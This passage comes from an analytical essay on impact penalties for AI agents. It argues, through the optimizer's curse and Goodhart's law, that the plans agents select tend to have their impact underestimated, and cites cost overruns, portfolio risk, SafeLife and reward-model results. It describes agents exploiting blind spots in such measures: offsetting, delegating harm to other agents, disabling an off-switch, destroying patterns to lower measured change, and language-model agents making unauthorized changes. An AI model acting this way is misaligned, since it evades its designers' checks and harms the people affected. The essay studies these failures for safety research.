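Both formulas depend on N only through m, the expected maximum. No simple exact formula for m exists, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for N between 2 and 100 million:

m ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

The table uses their values of m, with all variances still equal to 1.

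| Number of plans N | Expected maximum m | Underestimate at λ = 10, normal model | Underestimate for the first useful plan | Measured impact of the first useful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.4-fold | 5.9 times below typical |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 4.2-fold | 18 times below typical |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 6.5-fold | 42 times below typical |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 2.72 | 9.3-fold | 86 times below typical |
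| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 3.43 | 17-fold | 280 times below typical |

The underestimate grows slowly with the number of plans. In the normal model, going from ten plans to a million only about triples it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide to computing m, gives an upper bound on m of √(2 ln N), so squaring the number of plans raises the bound by only about 41%. The guide also gives a value of about 6.45 for ten billion draws, which would make the first useful plan's underestimate about 41-fold. A capable planner might well consider that many plans, since the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step.

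In the log-normal model, the first useful plan's true impact falls below typical by the same factor as the underestimate grows. A longer list of plans therefore gives the designers a plan whose true impact is lower but more severely underestimated. This reassuring drop in true impact would disappear if the measure had rare but enormous errors.

These figures also assume that the errors for different plans are independent, but real plans share parts. If two ways of cleaning a factory use the same solvent, an error in measuring the solvent's impact will affect the readings for both. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two options of equal value. To apply their example to impact, suppose two plans each have a true impact of 10, each reading is equally likely to be 8 or 12, and the agent chooses the plan with the lower reading. If the errors are independent, at least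 one reading will be 8 in three cases out of four, so the chosen plan's reading averages 9. If the errors are always the same, both readings are 8 or both are 12, so the chosen plan's reading averages 10.

Selection acts only on the errors that differ between plans. If half of the error variance in the normal model is common to all the useful plans, the expected underestimate at λ = 10 falls from 2.29 to 1.32. The common error remains, so a measure that ignores the solvent will still be wrong about every plan that uses it. But choosing among the plans doesn't make this error worse, because it is the same for all of them. Selecting from a million minor variations on one idea may therefore produce an underestimate closer to that from a few dozen independent plans.

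### Cost overruns in public projects

Governments choose public works much as the penalized agent chooses its first useful plan. They look for a large benefit relative to the estimated cost, and the final cost often exceeds the estimate. The economist Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, so persistent overruns must come from deception by the projects' promoters.

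Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that even if the forecasts for all proposed projects are right on average, the forecasts for the projects that governments approve will be too favorable on average. They prove this for any selection process that noisy forecasts influence, including one where politics or chance also plays a part.

To estimate the size of the effect, they used 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to simulate forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast. When it was 50%, the overrun was around 30%.

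They then copied the list ten times to get a larger pool and set the standard deviation at 40%. When they selected the top 10% of projects, forecasts understated costs by almost 40% and overstated benefits by almost 30%. Both errors grew rapidly as they selected a smaller share. The simulated errors are artificial, so they don't establish how much of any real overrun comes from selection. But selection alone can produce overruns as large as the 0% to 50% averages found in the 21 studies cited by Eliasson and Fosgerau. They accept that deception may also occur.

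A government that keeps getting overruns might demand a higher ratio of benefit to cost before approving projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this increases the average forecast error for approved projects, because a project needs a more favorable error to pass a higher threshold. The penalty weight λ sets the same kind of threshold for u/M, so starting with an even heavier penalty would not make the first reading more trustworthy.

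Selection was still worthwhile in their simulations because the approved projects had much better true benefit-cost ratios than the average proposal, even when errors were large. This matches the log-normal model, where the first useful plan is worse than it looks but better than most.

### Underestimated risk in investment portfolios

Researchers can compare portfolio forecasts with what happened later. An investor who wants the least risky mix of stocks has to estimate from past returns how much each stock's price varies and how the stocks move together. An optimizer then finds the mix with the lowest estimated risk.

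Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, tested this on daily returns for 400 large US stocks from 1991 to 1996. They divided the stocks into four groups of 100, used the first 600 days to find the least risky portfolio in each group, and measured its risk over the next 600. The actual risk, measured as a standard deviation, averaged 1.36 times the predicted risk. Markets might have become more volatile in the second period, so they swapped the periods, and the ratio was 1.44. When they assigned alternate days to the two periods, which removes most differences in market conditions, the ratio was 1.22. Their simulations with no market changes gave a ratio of 1.19.

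The last two figures are the best evidence here for selection itself, because their agreement leaves little for other causes to explain. Pafka and Kondor also looked at portfolios with fixed proportions, which don't depend on the estimates. In simulations with 100 assets and only 100 days of data, the estimated risk of an equal investment in every asset was right on average. Shepard found the same contrast in tests on about 1,800 US stocks over the ten years to April 2009. Forecasts consistently understated the risk of optimized portfolios but had no comparable bias for random portfolios of the same stocks.

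El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, derives the size of the error for normally distributed returns. With p assets and n observations, the optimized portfolio's estimated variance is roughly 1 − p/n times the variance of the best portfolio anyone could build with perfect information. For 100 assets and a year of daily returns, or about 250 observations, the estimate is about 40% below that best variance. The portfolio the optimizer selects is riskier than the best one, so the true underestimate is larger. By Pafka and Kondor's formulas, the selected portfolio's standard deviation would be about 1.67 times the predicted figure. El Karoui finds that the problem is worse for a broader class of distributions that includes heavier-tailed ones.

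An investor can divide money among 100 assets in infinitely many ways, but the underestimate of risk stays finite because similar portfolios share most of their errors. Its size depends on the number of assets rather than the number of possible portfolios, and it depends just as much on the amount of data. In Pafka and Kondor's simulations with 500 assets, the actual risk was three times the predicted risk with 750 days of data and 1.2 times with 3,000 days.

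## Kinds of plan whose impact is measured too low

In the models of the optimizer's curse, errors are random across plans. A real impact measure follows a fixed rule, so it tends to be wrong about whole kinds of plan. If every plan of some kind gets a reading that is too low, the error doesn't affect how those plans rank against each other, but it puts them all ahead of competing plans.

### Effects that arrive late

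An impact measure has to compare two worlds at some moment, and the stepwise baseline, in its simplest form, compares them just after each action. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt. Just after the action, the vase is still intact, so the measured impact is low. By the time the vase falls off and breaks, the baseline already has the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the measure never penalizes the agent for the breakage.

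Measuring impact at a later step still misses any effects that come after that step. *Conservative Agency*, for example, lets both worlds run on without the agent and compares them at one later step. Naiff and Goel find the same problem when an agent chooses its behavior for a whole window of time, because effects after the window aren't counted. If the comparison comes after a day, a leak that takes a month to flood a cellar will score lower than a burst pipe that does the same damage in an hour.

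### Effects that cancel out

The inaction baseline encourages offsetting, as when an agent rescues a vase from a belt and then puts it back on. Krakovna and colleagues tested this case and scored behavior from 0 to 1, where 1 meant leaving the rescued vase alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one with an inaction baseline and a common version of relative reachability scored 0.

Gains and losses can also cancel within a single total. One possible measure is empowerment, roughly the range of outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and leave its empowerment unchanged. A penalty on changes in empowerment would therefore not count the loss of the sushi.

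A bad default can hide harm in a similar way. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so a stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling it.

### Effects carried out by others

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself can do. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers measuring people's ability to achieve their goals instead, but uses the agent's ability as a simpler proxy. The proxy fails when an action changes the world without much changing what the agent can do.

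Naiff and Goel summarize an analysis by Stuart Armstrong of agents that build other agents. If the measure penalizes gains in the agent's own ability, a second agent outside its control can gain power without raising the measured impact. Persuading a person to act can have the same result. A measure that counts only losses of ability avoids this problem, but a very capable agent could still change a great deal while keeping all its own options.

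Armstrong also noticed that inaction baselines can underestimate impact when two agents are ready to do the same job. If either would finish it alone, one agent stopping would make little difference, so each has a measured impact near zero, however disruptive the job is.

The world variables that Armstrong and Levinstein propose don't depend on who acts, but any measure based on effects in the world needs a rule for whose effects to count. *Towards a New Impact Measure* points out that an agent penalized for everything that happens has a reason to interfere with other people, but if it isn't penalized for what others do, it has a reason to leave the "dirty work" to them.

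### Effects on things the measure leaves out

Relative reachability covers every possible state of the environment but gives each one the same weight, so losing a thousand states that people care about counts no more than losing a thousand that nobody would miss. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

The measure also depends on how many steps the agent would need to reach a state, regardless of what those steps would involve. A plan could leave a state one step away but make that step require enormous resources, and the measured impact would barely change.

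Nobody can compute the exact measure outside small test environments, because it requires the distance between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a representative set of states instead. Damage that affects none of those states would then count as zero impact.

### Effects in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Every plan then has a large measured impact, and a bad plan's harm adds comparatively little to it.

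The effect on the order of plans is the same as when news of an AI's actions added a fixed impact to every useful plan. Suppose a gentle plan has a reward of 1 and a true impact of 1, while a harmful plan has a reward of 1.2 and a true impact of 10. If chaotic changes nobody cares about add 50 to both measured impacts, the harmful plan comes first, because its ratio of reward to measured impact (1.2/60) is slightly higher than the gentle plan's (1/51). The harmful plan's measured impact is above its true impact, and is too low only relative to the gentle plan's.

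Lindner and colleagues describe this as a choice between an agent that does nothing and an agent whose penalty no longer separates harm from chaotic change. Coarser variables help only partly, since large-scale weather is chaotic too. Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only predictable effects, but then a harm that the agent can't foresee is measured as zero, whatever its size.

### Effects that the agent predicts wrongly

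To measure a plan's impact in advance, an agent has to predict what would happen if it carried out the plan and what would happen if it did nothing. At least one of these predictions is about something that never happens. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models used as simulators of the world misjudge the effects of actions that nobody took. In the board game Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously, an agent planned its moves using a language model as the simulator, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game. When the model didn't have the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were in the real game.

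*EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven models as simulators and found that they were much less accurate when an action changed the environment than when it did not. This is a problem for an impact measure, whose purpose is to predict changes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that simulated predictions were unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially over longer periods.

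None of these results shows that models usually underestimate impact. But even if a model overestimates the impact of some plans and underestimates that of others, the optimizer's curse would favor plans whose consequences the model has missed.

### The nearest unblocked neighbor

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about the "nearest unblocked neighbor" gives another reason to expect agents to end up in blind spots. Suppose an agent's best plan is harmful and the designers add a penalty that blocks it. Similar plans still earn nearly the same reward by nearly the same means, so the next best plan is likely to be one of them. That plan may do much the same damage in a way that the definition of impact doesn't cover.

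Suppose the penalty stops the household robot from taking the direct path through the vase. A neighboring path takes only 0.2 seconds longer and brushes against the table, so the vase rocks and falls after the measuring period ends. If this path's measured impact is lower than the safe detour's, the robot never takes the detour, because the neighboring path also has more reward. This can happen even if the robot knows nothing about vases or measuring periods.

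In the previous section's log-normal model, reward and measurement error were independent. Here they are correlated, because what makes the plan rewarding also makes it harmful, and the plan differs from the blocked one mainly in its measured impact. The model may therefore understate the problem.

However, the detour is also a small change from the direct path. A penalty works as intended when the easiest way to lower the measured impact is to do less damage, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show how often that happens. It does suggest that blocking bad plans one at a time won't help designers much, especially with a capable agent that considers many variations.

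Naiff and Goel are more hopeful, arguing that an impact measure mostly needs to be accurate for low-impact actions, since those are the ones the agent will take. But the agent takes actions with low *measured* impact, so the measure also has to score high-impact actions high enough that the agent avoids them.

### What better measures fix

One reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that a better measure can deal with a whole kind of plan at once. In three small test environments, Krakovna and colleagues got near-optimal behavior by combining a stepwise baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility. The agent left sushi alone, kept a vase safe and didn't push a box into a corner. However, for each environment they tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted, which designers who lower a penalty in the real world don't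 have.

**Undoing.** The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back, and *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves a similar result for its own penalty, which adds up absolute changes and so can never go down. But the agent then has no incentive to clean up either, as with the open front door. Lindner and colleagues discuss an alternative that keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for every moment the task remains complete. They object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing might also outweigh other side effects. They also object that many tasks have no clear finished state and that the agent would gain a reason to resist shutdown, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

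**Delay.** Krakovna and colleagues let both worlds run on without the agent and compare their futures, giving less weight to later steps. This handles the example of the vase on the conveyor belt. But if the weight shrinks by 1% per step, permanent damage that begins 500 steps later counts about 0.7% as much as the same damage starting immediately. The method also needs a simulator, and they used a perfect one.

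**Size.** An older measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, so any irreversible action gets the maximum score and further damage can't raise it. In the box environment, every useful push was irreversible, and agents with this measure pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability fixed this by counting how many states each push made unreachable.

Fixing one gap in an impact measure can also create another. An earlier experiment showed that measures that ignore gains in ability let an agent disable its off-switch without a penalty. Counting gains solves that problem, but it also gives the agent a reason to let another agent gain the power instead.

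### A penalty that increased damage

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. There are fragile green patterns nearby, which don't affect the reward. Some levels also have "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

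Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the goals and the agent's own position. They then tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. To score side effects, they compared the typical distribution of cells of each color over 1,000 further steps with what it would have been without the agent. These were the average results for removing red cells in levels with spawners:

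| Penalty weight λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Because the yellow patterns are random, their damage score is about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone, as it did with no penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.5 or 1.0, the agent destroyed nearly all of them, because each new yellow cell counted as a change from the starting state. Destroying them increased the actual side effects but reduced the measured ones.

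Designers who lowered the weight from 1.5 to 1.0 would get their first useful agent, and its effect on the green patterns would look reassuringly small. This is only a rough analogy to gradual lowering, because Wainwright and Eckersley trained a separate agent for each weight and raised the penalty during training. The result also depended on the task. When the agent had to create patterns instead, yellow damage stayed around 0.1 up to a weight of 1.0. In removal levels without spawners, a weight of 1.0 reduced green damage from 0.27 to 0.19 with little loss of performance. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected such a crude penalty to do badly when the environment changes by itself.

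### A single auxiliary goal in the same environment

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The auxiliary goal had to be one that an agent could learn in an environment with billions of states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, whatever it happened to represent. The penalty was how much an action changed the agent's estimated ability to collect that reward.

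This arbitrary goal worked surprisingly well. Side effects fell to 28% of those caused by an agent trained without a penalty in the easiest creation task, 39% in a creation task with spawners and 63% in a task with more green patterns. In the removal task they fell by about a quarter. Task reward fell only in the levels with more green patterns.

Turner and colleagues also varied the penalty weight in the easiest task. At a weight of 5, the agent did nothing. At 1 it earned a reward of 3.2 with a side-effect score of 0.34, at 0.5 it earned 12.1 with a score of 0.99, and at 0.1 it earned 30.9 with a score of 2.19. Without a penalty, it earned 31.4 with a score of 4.25. Advocates of gradual lowering hope for this kind of smooth transition, and there is no sign of a harmful plan coming first.

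However, the side-effect score covered only green cells, so in the task with spawners it could not have included the damage to yellow patterns that Wainwright and Eckersley had found. Turner and colleagues also mention that an agent might have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values.

The learned estimates also caused problems. Using four auxiliary goals instead of one lowered reward from 30.9 to 9.6 and raised side effects from 2.19 to 3.77. This was unexpected because more goals had helped in *Conservative Agency*. The penalty also helped less when every training level was new, with a side-effect score of 3.93 compared with 5.04 without the penalty.

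### Tests on language-model agents

Most recent tests involve language models that can send messages or edit files, and measure side effects afterward instead of subtracting a penalty for them from a reward. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. A test that checked only task completion would have passed these runs.

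Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Violations were about twice as common when records depended on each other or related records were in different tools. The test doesn't measure how serious a change is, and it leaves out long tasks and effects that carry over between sessions.

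How much harm an evaluator finds also depends on the evidence it examines. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) used one language model to read the record of what an agent did and another to inspect the environment afterward. In two test environments, the judge that read the record found 53% of confirmed harms, while the two judges together found 94%. On a separate set of computer tasks, the figures were 67% and 77%. A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the judge that saw only the environment.

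In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) subtract a penalty from an agent's score. Several smaller models rate each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between those ratings and the ratings for a safe default action. In a text adventure with labeled ethical violations, they adjusted the penalty's weight, λ, after each step to target a 10% violation rate. The rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

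Their analysis runs into the earlier problem of plans whose measured impact is tiny. The penalty weight needed to guarantee safety is at most the largest reward advantage over the default divided by the smallest penalty for any harmful action. This limit becomes very large if the ratings give a harmful action a penalty near zero. Their proof that a heavy enough penalty always leads back to the safe default assumes that every other action has a penalty above zero.

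## When the first useful plan is also a dangerous one

When an agent finally acts, the optimizer's curse gives designers reason to suspect that the measure tends to understate the plan's impact. It doesn't imply that the plan has the largest underestimate or that it does a lot of damage. In the log-normal model, the first useful plan was gentler than most, and other plans had larger underestimates, so some further cause is needed to explain a dangerous first choice.

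### Underestimates by factor and by amount

A plan with a true impact of 0.01 and a measured impact of 0.0001 is harmless, even though its impact is underestimated a hundredfold. The difference T − M is a better sign of danger than the ratio. None of the measures described earlier can go below zero, so T − M cannot exceed T. The impact of a plan with a true impact of 3 can be underestimated by at most 3, whereas a harmless plan's impact can be overstated by any amount.

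A plan with reward u beats inaction only if its measured impact M is below u/λ, where λ is the penalty weight. The first useful plan's true impact T is therefore underestimated by between T − u/λ and T. If rewards are at most 1 and the agent first acts at λ = 10, the underestimate is within 0.1 of the plan's true impact. So if the first useful plan's impact is underestimated by a large absolute amount, its true impact is also large.

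### A few badly measured plans

Suppose all plans have the same task reward, so the first useful plan is the one with the lowest measured impact. There are 1,000 ordinary plans, whose true impacts have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. Their measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, so about two-thirds of the measurements are within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. There are also ten hazardous plans, each with about 1,100 times the true impact of the median ordinary plan. The measure overstates their impact as often as it understates it, but the errors have a standard deviation of 5 on the log scale, so about a third of the measurements are wrong by a factor of more than 148.

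The lowest of the 1,000 ordinary readings is typically 37 times below the median. To come first, a hazardous plan needs an underestimate of about 1,100 × 37, or 41,000-fold. An underestimate that large is 2.1 standard deviations of the plan's log error, so any one hazardous plan has about a 1.7% chance of coming first. The chance that at least one hazardous plan comes first is 16% with ten such plans and roughly 80% with a hundred.

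| Standard deviation of hazardous plans' log error | Two-thirds of their readings are within a factor of | First plan hazardous, with 10 hazardous plans | First plan hazardous, with 100 hazardous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | almost never | almost never |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | 55 | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 148 | 16% | 81% |

With ten hazardous plans and the largest errors, the designers get an ordinary plan about five times in six. Its true impact is typically one-eighteenth of the median for ordinary plans, and the measure understates that impact only about twofold. In the remaining cases, they get a plan about 20,000 times as harmful. The plan whose impact is most underestimated is hazardous about 99% of the time, but the underestimate is typically around 2,200-fold, which isn't enough to put that plan first.

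Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* has a similar example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate has about a 90% chance of getting one of the bad ones, although every estimate is unbiased. If all the estimates had a standard deviation of $2, this would almost never happen.

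In the impact example, an unusually low reading is a warning. When ten of the 1,010 plans are hazardous, a plan whose reading is 55 times below the ordinary median has about a one in ten chance of being hazardous. That chance rises to about three in four at 150 times below the median and 99% at 400 times below. Yet the measure would look good in a general test, because the correlation between log true impact and log measured impact across all the plans is about 0.86.

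Researchers who study success in business have found the same pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which performance depends on merit and on how strongly circumstances amplify early luck. If amplification varies more than merit does, the top performers tend to be those with the most amplification, and the second best have the highest expected merit. The paper illustrates this with 8,297 acts in the US music charts. Among acts that had reached the top 20, the next single peaked on average between 40th and 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single.

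Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, reach a similar conclusion about an employer who judges workers by a noisy signal. If workers can alter the noise, the employer should keep only those whose signals fall in a middle range. Designers have the same reason to distrust an extremely low reading when error varies widely between plans, even if the agent that picked it isn't manipulating anything.

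### Reasons to trust the lowest reading

Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with an observation that counts against much of this worry. If two quantities are jointly normal and positively correlated, and only one is visible, the option with the highest visible value will usually have a less extreme hidden value, but its expected hidden value is still the highest. Likewise, if log true impact and log measured impact are jointly normal and positively correlated, the plan with the lowest measured impact has the lowest expected true impact, even if the measurement is far too low. With a correlation of only 0.3, the plan with the lowest of 1,000 measurements has a log true impact about one standard deviation below the mean, on average. Designers who distrusted the measurement and chose another plan with the same reward would get more impact on average.

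Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a related result in which the error can depend on the goal. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the measure is the true goal plus an error, and the two are jointly normal. Let a be the goal's variance, b the error's variance and c their covariance. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal is approximately

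(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

If a is greater than b, this is positive for every possible c, so the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between goal and measure among the selected options falls to zero. This result doesn't apply to the example with hazardous plans because an ordinary group and a much more variable one don't together form a joint normal distribution.

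The impact of a catastrophic plan might also be too large to misread. Suppose a reasonable plan has a reward of 0.5 and a reading of 10, no reward exceeds 1, and every catastrophe has a true impact of at least a million. A catastrophe can come first only if its reading is below 20, which would underestimate its impact more than 50,000-fold. To make that error, Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which tracks millions of varied quantities, would have to miss nearly all of the change across them. Better measurement also reduces the risk quickly. In the earlier table, the risk with ten hazardous plans falls from 16% to 0.2% if two-thirds of the readings for such plans are within a factor of 20 instead of 148.

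This seems to be the best reason for optimism, but it only works if a plan's measured impact grows with its damage. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes the regressional form, in which selecting on a measure also selects for its noise, from the extremal form, in which selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One of its examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. An impact measure calibrated only on small plans could fail in the same way. If the measure misses a plan's harm entirely, the size of that harm doesn't affect the reading.

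### Heavy-tailed errors

The results so far assume normal or log-normal errors. Extreme values are far more common when errors are heavy-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains how this affects a score that is the sum of true value and error. With normal distributions, each further step outward is much rarer than the last, so a very high score usually comes from a fairly high value plus a fairly large error. With heavy tails, it more likely comes from a single extreme component, which is nearly always the error if error has the heavier tail.

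*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves several results for errors that are independent of the goal. When the error and the goal are both normally distributed, the measure stays useful under very strong selection. For example, if the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, the measure should stay informative until selection reaches roughly the top four options in a million. When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the goal improves at first and then levels off as selection gets stronger.

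Power-law errors, whose extreme values become rarer only in proportion to some power of their size, are worse. With a bounded goal, harder selection first improves the goal, then returns it to what a random choice would have given. Along the way, the goal and the measure become negatively correlated among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even if the overall correlation is 0.99, selecting less than about the top 14% can be counterproductive.

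*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) describes a similar reversal in a simulated market of 50 firms. Half of the entrants had high skill, and each firm's performance was its skill plus luck that it kept for life. In every period, new entrants replaced the worst-performing 10%. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With very heavy-tailed luck, that share rose, then fell back to around half, because only an extraordinarily lucky firm could survive that long. When firms drew new luck in every period, selection worked even with heavy tails. A fixed impact formula resembles the case of lifelong luck, since designers get the same wrong reading for a plan however often they apply the formula.

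In all of these examples, selection at worst returns the goal to its average. It can't push the goal below average as long as error is independent of true value, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold.

If error depends on true value, there is no such floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet selection makes the expected goal infinitely bad. Only the error's tail changes, becoming slightly heavier for worse outcomes. In their formula, the probability density of an extreme error falls off with the fifth power of its size at the best outcome, and the exponent approaches four as outcomes get worse. Designers who checked only the errors' average and spread would find nothing wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors tend to accompany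 low values of the goal and selection drives the expected goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Heavy-tailed errors aren't necessary for this failure either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a true value with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 2, stronger selection improves the true value without limit. But if the error disappears whenever the true value is more than 1 away from average, stronger selection eventually produces only near-average options. An option that scores 10 then has either a true value of 10 or a near-average value and an error of at least 9, and the second is far more likely. Similarly, making an impact measure perfect for the gentlest plans while leaving it noisy for middling ones could make its lowest readings less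 trustworthy.

### Evidence from reward models

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how developers train language models. Developers often reward a model based on scores from a second model, called a reward model, and subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's behavior has moved from the original's. This penalty resembles an impact penalty with the original model as its baseline.

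They prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, the trained model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the original but very occasionally does something with an enormous reward. Reward per unit of penalty then has no upper limit, so even a huge λ wouldn't keep the model from changing. Limiting the reward for each output prevents this, which supports Armstrong and Levinstein's request for a bounded u. Limiting only the average reward doesn't help, because the model can reach that limit with almost no penalty.

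Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the trained model's true value rises without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero. This result favors lowering a penalty, although the penalty here is meant to keep the model where the reward is reliable.

They then tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found none extreme enough to cause trouble.

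This is reassuring for those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimizing too hard against a reward model reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and quality are not independent. If they are right, dependence would be a more important risk than heavy-tailed errors for impact measures too.

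### Applying the theorems to a penalty

These theorems concern errors in the objective that an agent pursues, whereas M is only part of the objective. At a fixed λ, the agent's score can be written as

u − λM = (u − λT) + λ(T − M),

so u − λT plays the role of the true goal and λ(T − M) is the error. However, a bounded reward and a nonnegative M put a ceiling on the score. The theorems describe what happens as the score rises without limit, so they don't apply directly.

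They fit the first useful plan better. That plan has the highest u/M, and

ln(u/M) = ln(u/T) + ln(T/M).

Here the true goal is the log of reward per unit of true impact, and the error is the log of the underestimate. Both can be arbitrarily large. The result depends on whether the logarithm of the underestimate is heavy-tailed, which is a stricter condition than the underestimate itself being heavy-tailed. Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed on the ordinary scale, but their logarithms are normal, which is why they caused only moderate trouble in the earlier model.

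Power-law factors are an intermediate case. Suppose the measure understates the impact of half of all plans at least twofold, a tenth of them at least tenfold and a thousandth of them at least a thousandfold, regardless of reward or true impact. As before, let the logs of u and T each have a variance of 1. The first useful plan's true impact is then about 2.7 times lower than a typical plan's, and considering more plans barely changes this. But the measure understates that impact by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of plans considered, from about 660 with a thousand plans to 660,000 with a million.

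If the logarithm of the underestimate has an even heavier tail, the first useful plan is no better than one drawn at random. A commenter on the 2023 post objected to calling this outcome "catastrophic", since it only takes the designers back to where they started. The reply was that a random outcome from a superintelligent system might irreversibly put the whole world into a random state. But if a household robot's available plans are mostly harmless, the plan it selects will usually be harmless too, even with terrible independent errors.

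El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, more speculatively, that if a measure can't take extreme values but the true goal can, the extreme errors come from the goal itself. When a plan's measured impact M is near zero, the underestimate T − M is almost equal to its true impact T. If true impacts are heavy-tailed among such plans, absolute underestimates are heavy-tailed too, whatever formula produced the measurements.

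### How a wider search changes the balance

A more capable agent considers more plans. According to Liu and Tsay, James March showed in 1991 that as the number of competitors grows, the one with the most variable performance is increasingly likely to win, whatever its average. Hazardous plans with highly variable readings have the same advantage. The table shows how often a hazardous plan comes first, with the ratio held at one hazardous plan for every hundred ordinary ones.

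| Ordinary plans | Hazardous plans | Log error of 5 for hazardous plans | Log error of 3 for hazardous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 70% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% |

The wider search also finds ordinary plans with less impact, but their measured impact falls more slowly than that of the underestimated plans. With the larger error, a measure that gave a safe first plan in nearly every small-scale test would almost always fail with a thousand times as many plans.

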